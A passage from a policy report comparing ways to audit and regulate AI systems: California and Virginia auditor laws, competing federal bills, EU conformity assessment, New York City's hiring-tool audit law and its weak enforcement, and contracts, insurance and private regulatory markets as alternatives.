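An earlier version of AB 1405 would have made auditors wait 12 months after auditing a company before taking a job there. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply as soon as their part in it ends.

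These laws let California remove bad auditors, but they don't give developers any new duty that an audit could show they had broken. Their main value may be as a foundation for other laws. SB 1119, which Newsom signed a day later, requires companies that run companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

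The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405. Its witness, Laura Bennett, told a committee that the bill was "premature" because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal. The final text partly addresses this objection by requiring auditors to follow recognised standards only where appropriate ones exist. But waiting for standards also has a drawback, because companies already sell AI audits and buyers have little way to tell good ones from bad. State officials estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

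### Virginia and Congress

Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study whether the state should license verification organisations. A companion act, the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, set a deadline of 1 November 2026 for the commission's report. The study's budget was $25,000. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended.

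Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In early December there were three main proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*:

| Proposal | Who evaluates models | Main difference |
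|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Every advanced model needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet standards set by the government |

All three would let the government block dangerous models, which the Illinois law does not. A large developer can absorb a $3 million fine much more easily than a blocked launch. None of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from passing new ones on several of the same subjects. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

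The White House has meanwhile given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Self-checks and notified bodies in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. There are two main routes. Under internal control, the provider examines its own quality management and technical documents, then signs a declaration that the system complies. Under the other route, a notified body, which is an outside organisation approved by a national authority, examines them and issues a certificate.

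Internal control is enough for most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including education, credit scoring and hiring, so a tool that rejects job applicants would not need a notified body. Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, need one unless the provider has fully applied the relevant standards. AI in products already covered by EU safety laws goes through those laws' procedures. The medical assistant would probably count as a medical device if it recommended doses for individual patients, and would then need a notified body.

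European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers. Providers can use other methods, but must then show that they are good enough. A standard can therefore supply the test methods and limits that the Act leaves out, and make it easier to determine whether a provider has complied.

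The standards were not ready in time, which was a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

After those dates, national authorities will be able to take a system off the market and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay €300 million, roughly a hundred times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation. But for most of the listed uses, only the provider will assess the system before sale. This self-check still has some value because the provider takes legal responsibility for its declaration and must keep the documents for ten years. That will deter careless providers only if authorities regularly ask for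 the documents.

### What happened in New York City

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools, since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool to substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions only if the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share it selects from the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so the employer could publish this figure and keep using the tool, though the employer might be sued under other discrimination laws.

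For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The study could not establish how many of the employers without published audits had broken the law, because some may have been using tools the law doesn't cover or no tool at all. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool. If they decide it doesn't, they don't have to publish anything, including that decision. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. The tools may treat groups that evenly, or employers with worse results may have concluded that the law didn't apply to them.

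In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department.

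Few people complained, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants seldom know that software played a part. A law like this needs a regulator that looks for breaches and a way to tell who has to comply. The Illinois law makes it easier to tell who has to comply. Its thresholds are numerical, it covers only a handful of companies, and the state will publish a list of registered developers, so outsiders may notice if one is missing. But it shares the New York law's other weakness, which is that an auditor can complete the work correctly without anyone having decided what result would be acceptable.

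### Contracts, insurance and lawsuits

A customer can create all four elements without a new law. The hospital's contract could require each new version of the medical assistant to pass the 5,000-question test before patients use it. It could let the hospital stop using and paying for the assistant as soon as a version fails. It could also name a second laboratory whose result would settle any dispute.

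Governments can do the same with much more buying power. Fox-Sowell reports that California has tightened its oversight of AI suppliers seeking state contracts and requires them to address risks such as bias and harmful content. Procurement works best for harms that the buyer notices. It does little to protect strangers whose computers an AI agent attacks. A small hospital may also have to accept a large developer's standard terms.

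Insurers have a financial reason to prevent the harms they cover. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because explosions were common and expensive. An AI insurer could similarly require an audit, charge less after a good result and withdraw cover after a bad one. AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, combines audits with insurance in this way.

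Boiler insurers could learn from many similar explosions, but insurers of frontier AI have few past losses to base prices on. Policies also cap payouts, so an insurer that would pay at most $50 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident costs $50 million or $5 billion. Insurance is therefore better suited to losses such as mistaken refunds and leaked records than to catastrophes.

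A legislature can also reward audited developers with protection in court. According to the successive bill texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a 2025 version would have given developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in lawsuits over injury or property damage if a state-approved private body had certified their products. A plaintiff would have needed evidence of carelessness to overcome that presumption, much of which only the developer would hold.

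Such protection could persuade developers to volunteer for audits, but injured people would bear the losses if the certificate was wrong. California's legislature dropped the idea. In the final law, an audit that follows a state-identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

Audits can also produce evidence against the company that pays for them. Cooley warns that reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. Auditors and courts may see only the blander assessments if companies send the frankest ones through lawyers. A law could reduce the incentive to hide problems by lowering penalties for those a company reports and fixes promptly, while keeping them high for those it conceals.

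### Competing private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, would have private bodies do the regulating as well as the auditing. In *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper, Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark proposed a system that works roughly like this:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods will achieve those outcomes.
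3. AI companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government monitors the results and can withdraw a regulator's licence.

Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical expertise and speed to regulate AI in detail, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable. Private regulators could afford to hire experts, and competition would reward those that found cheaper or more effective methods. One regulator might rely on live monitoring and another on inspecting training records. SB 813 includes a small part of this idea by letting applicants propose their own methods, but California does not set the outcomes or require any developer to take part.

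Regulatory markets depend on the government's ability to measure outcomes. For medical AI assistants, the government could sample answers from each regulator's clients. If one regulator's clients gave 2 harmful answers in 10,000 and another's gave 9, the government would know which licence to review. For catastrophes, every regulator would have a perfect record until the first disaster, so the government would have to judge the regulators' methods directly. That requires the expertise the system was supposed to make unnecessary. Regulatory markets therefore look more promising for frequent, measurable harms than for the risks that the Illinois law covers.

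### Objections to compulsory audits

Companies may shop for lenient auditors, and Europe's experience with medical devices suggests that some will find them. In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with the design flaws of a recalled one, and found a certifier prepared to approve it. The EU adopted stricter rules for these certifiers, known as notified bodies, in 2017. California's power to suspend or remove auditors should deter the worst offenders, but auditors in Gujarat faced a similar threat and still reported false readings. The reforms that worked in Gujarat included assigning auditors at random and repeating measurements, but neither Illinois nor California requires these measures.

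Others expect audits to become a box-ticking exercise. The Illinois law lets auditors test whether controls work, but a lazy auditor could only read the policies, interview the people named in them and sign the report. Longer checklists would not help much. The attorney general's office would probably do more good by reading the reports closely and questioning the auditors who found nothing.

Companies also complain that rules differ between states. Levi and colleagues call the state laws an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that those of California, New York and Illinois are similar enough to form a de facto national standard. The second view seems closer to the truth for frontier developers. All three laws use the same revenue threshold and much the same definition of a frontier model. Illinois and New York require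 developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and California within 15 days, so reporting within 72 hours meets all three deadlines. Only Illinois requires an audit of the developer's framework. Fragmentation would become a bigger problem if other states also required audits but set conflicting criteria.

The cost to small firms depends on who requires the audit. Illinois exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less, so even a $600,000 audit would cost the companies it covers less than 0.12% of annual revenue. Customers and insurers may not exempt small firms. A start-up with $2 million in revenue would spend 5% of it on a $100,000 audit, and 25% if five hospitals each required a separate one. If the hospitals agreed on the criteria first, they could all rely on one report.
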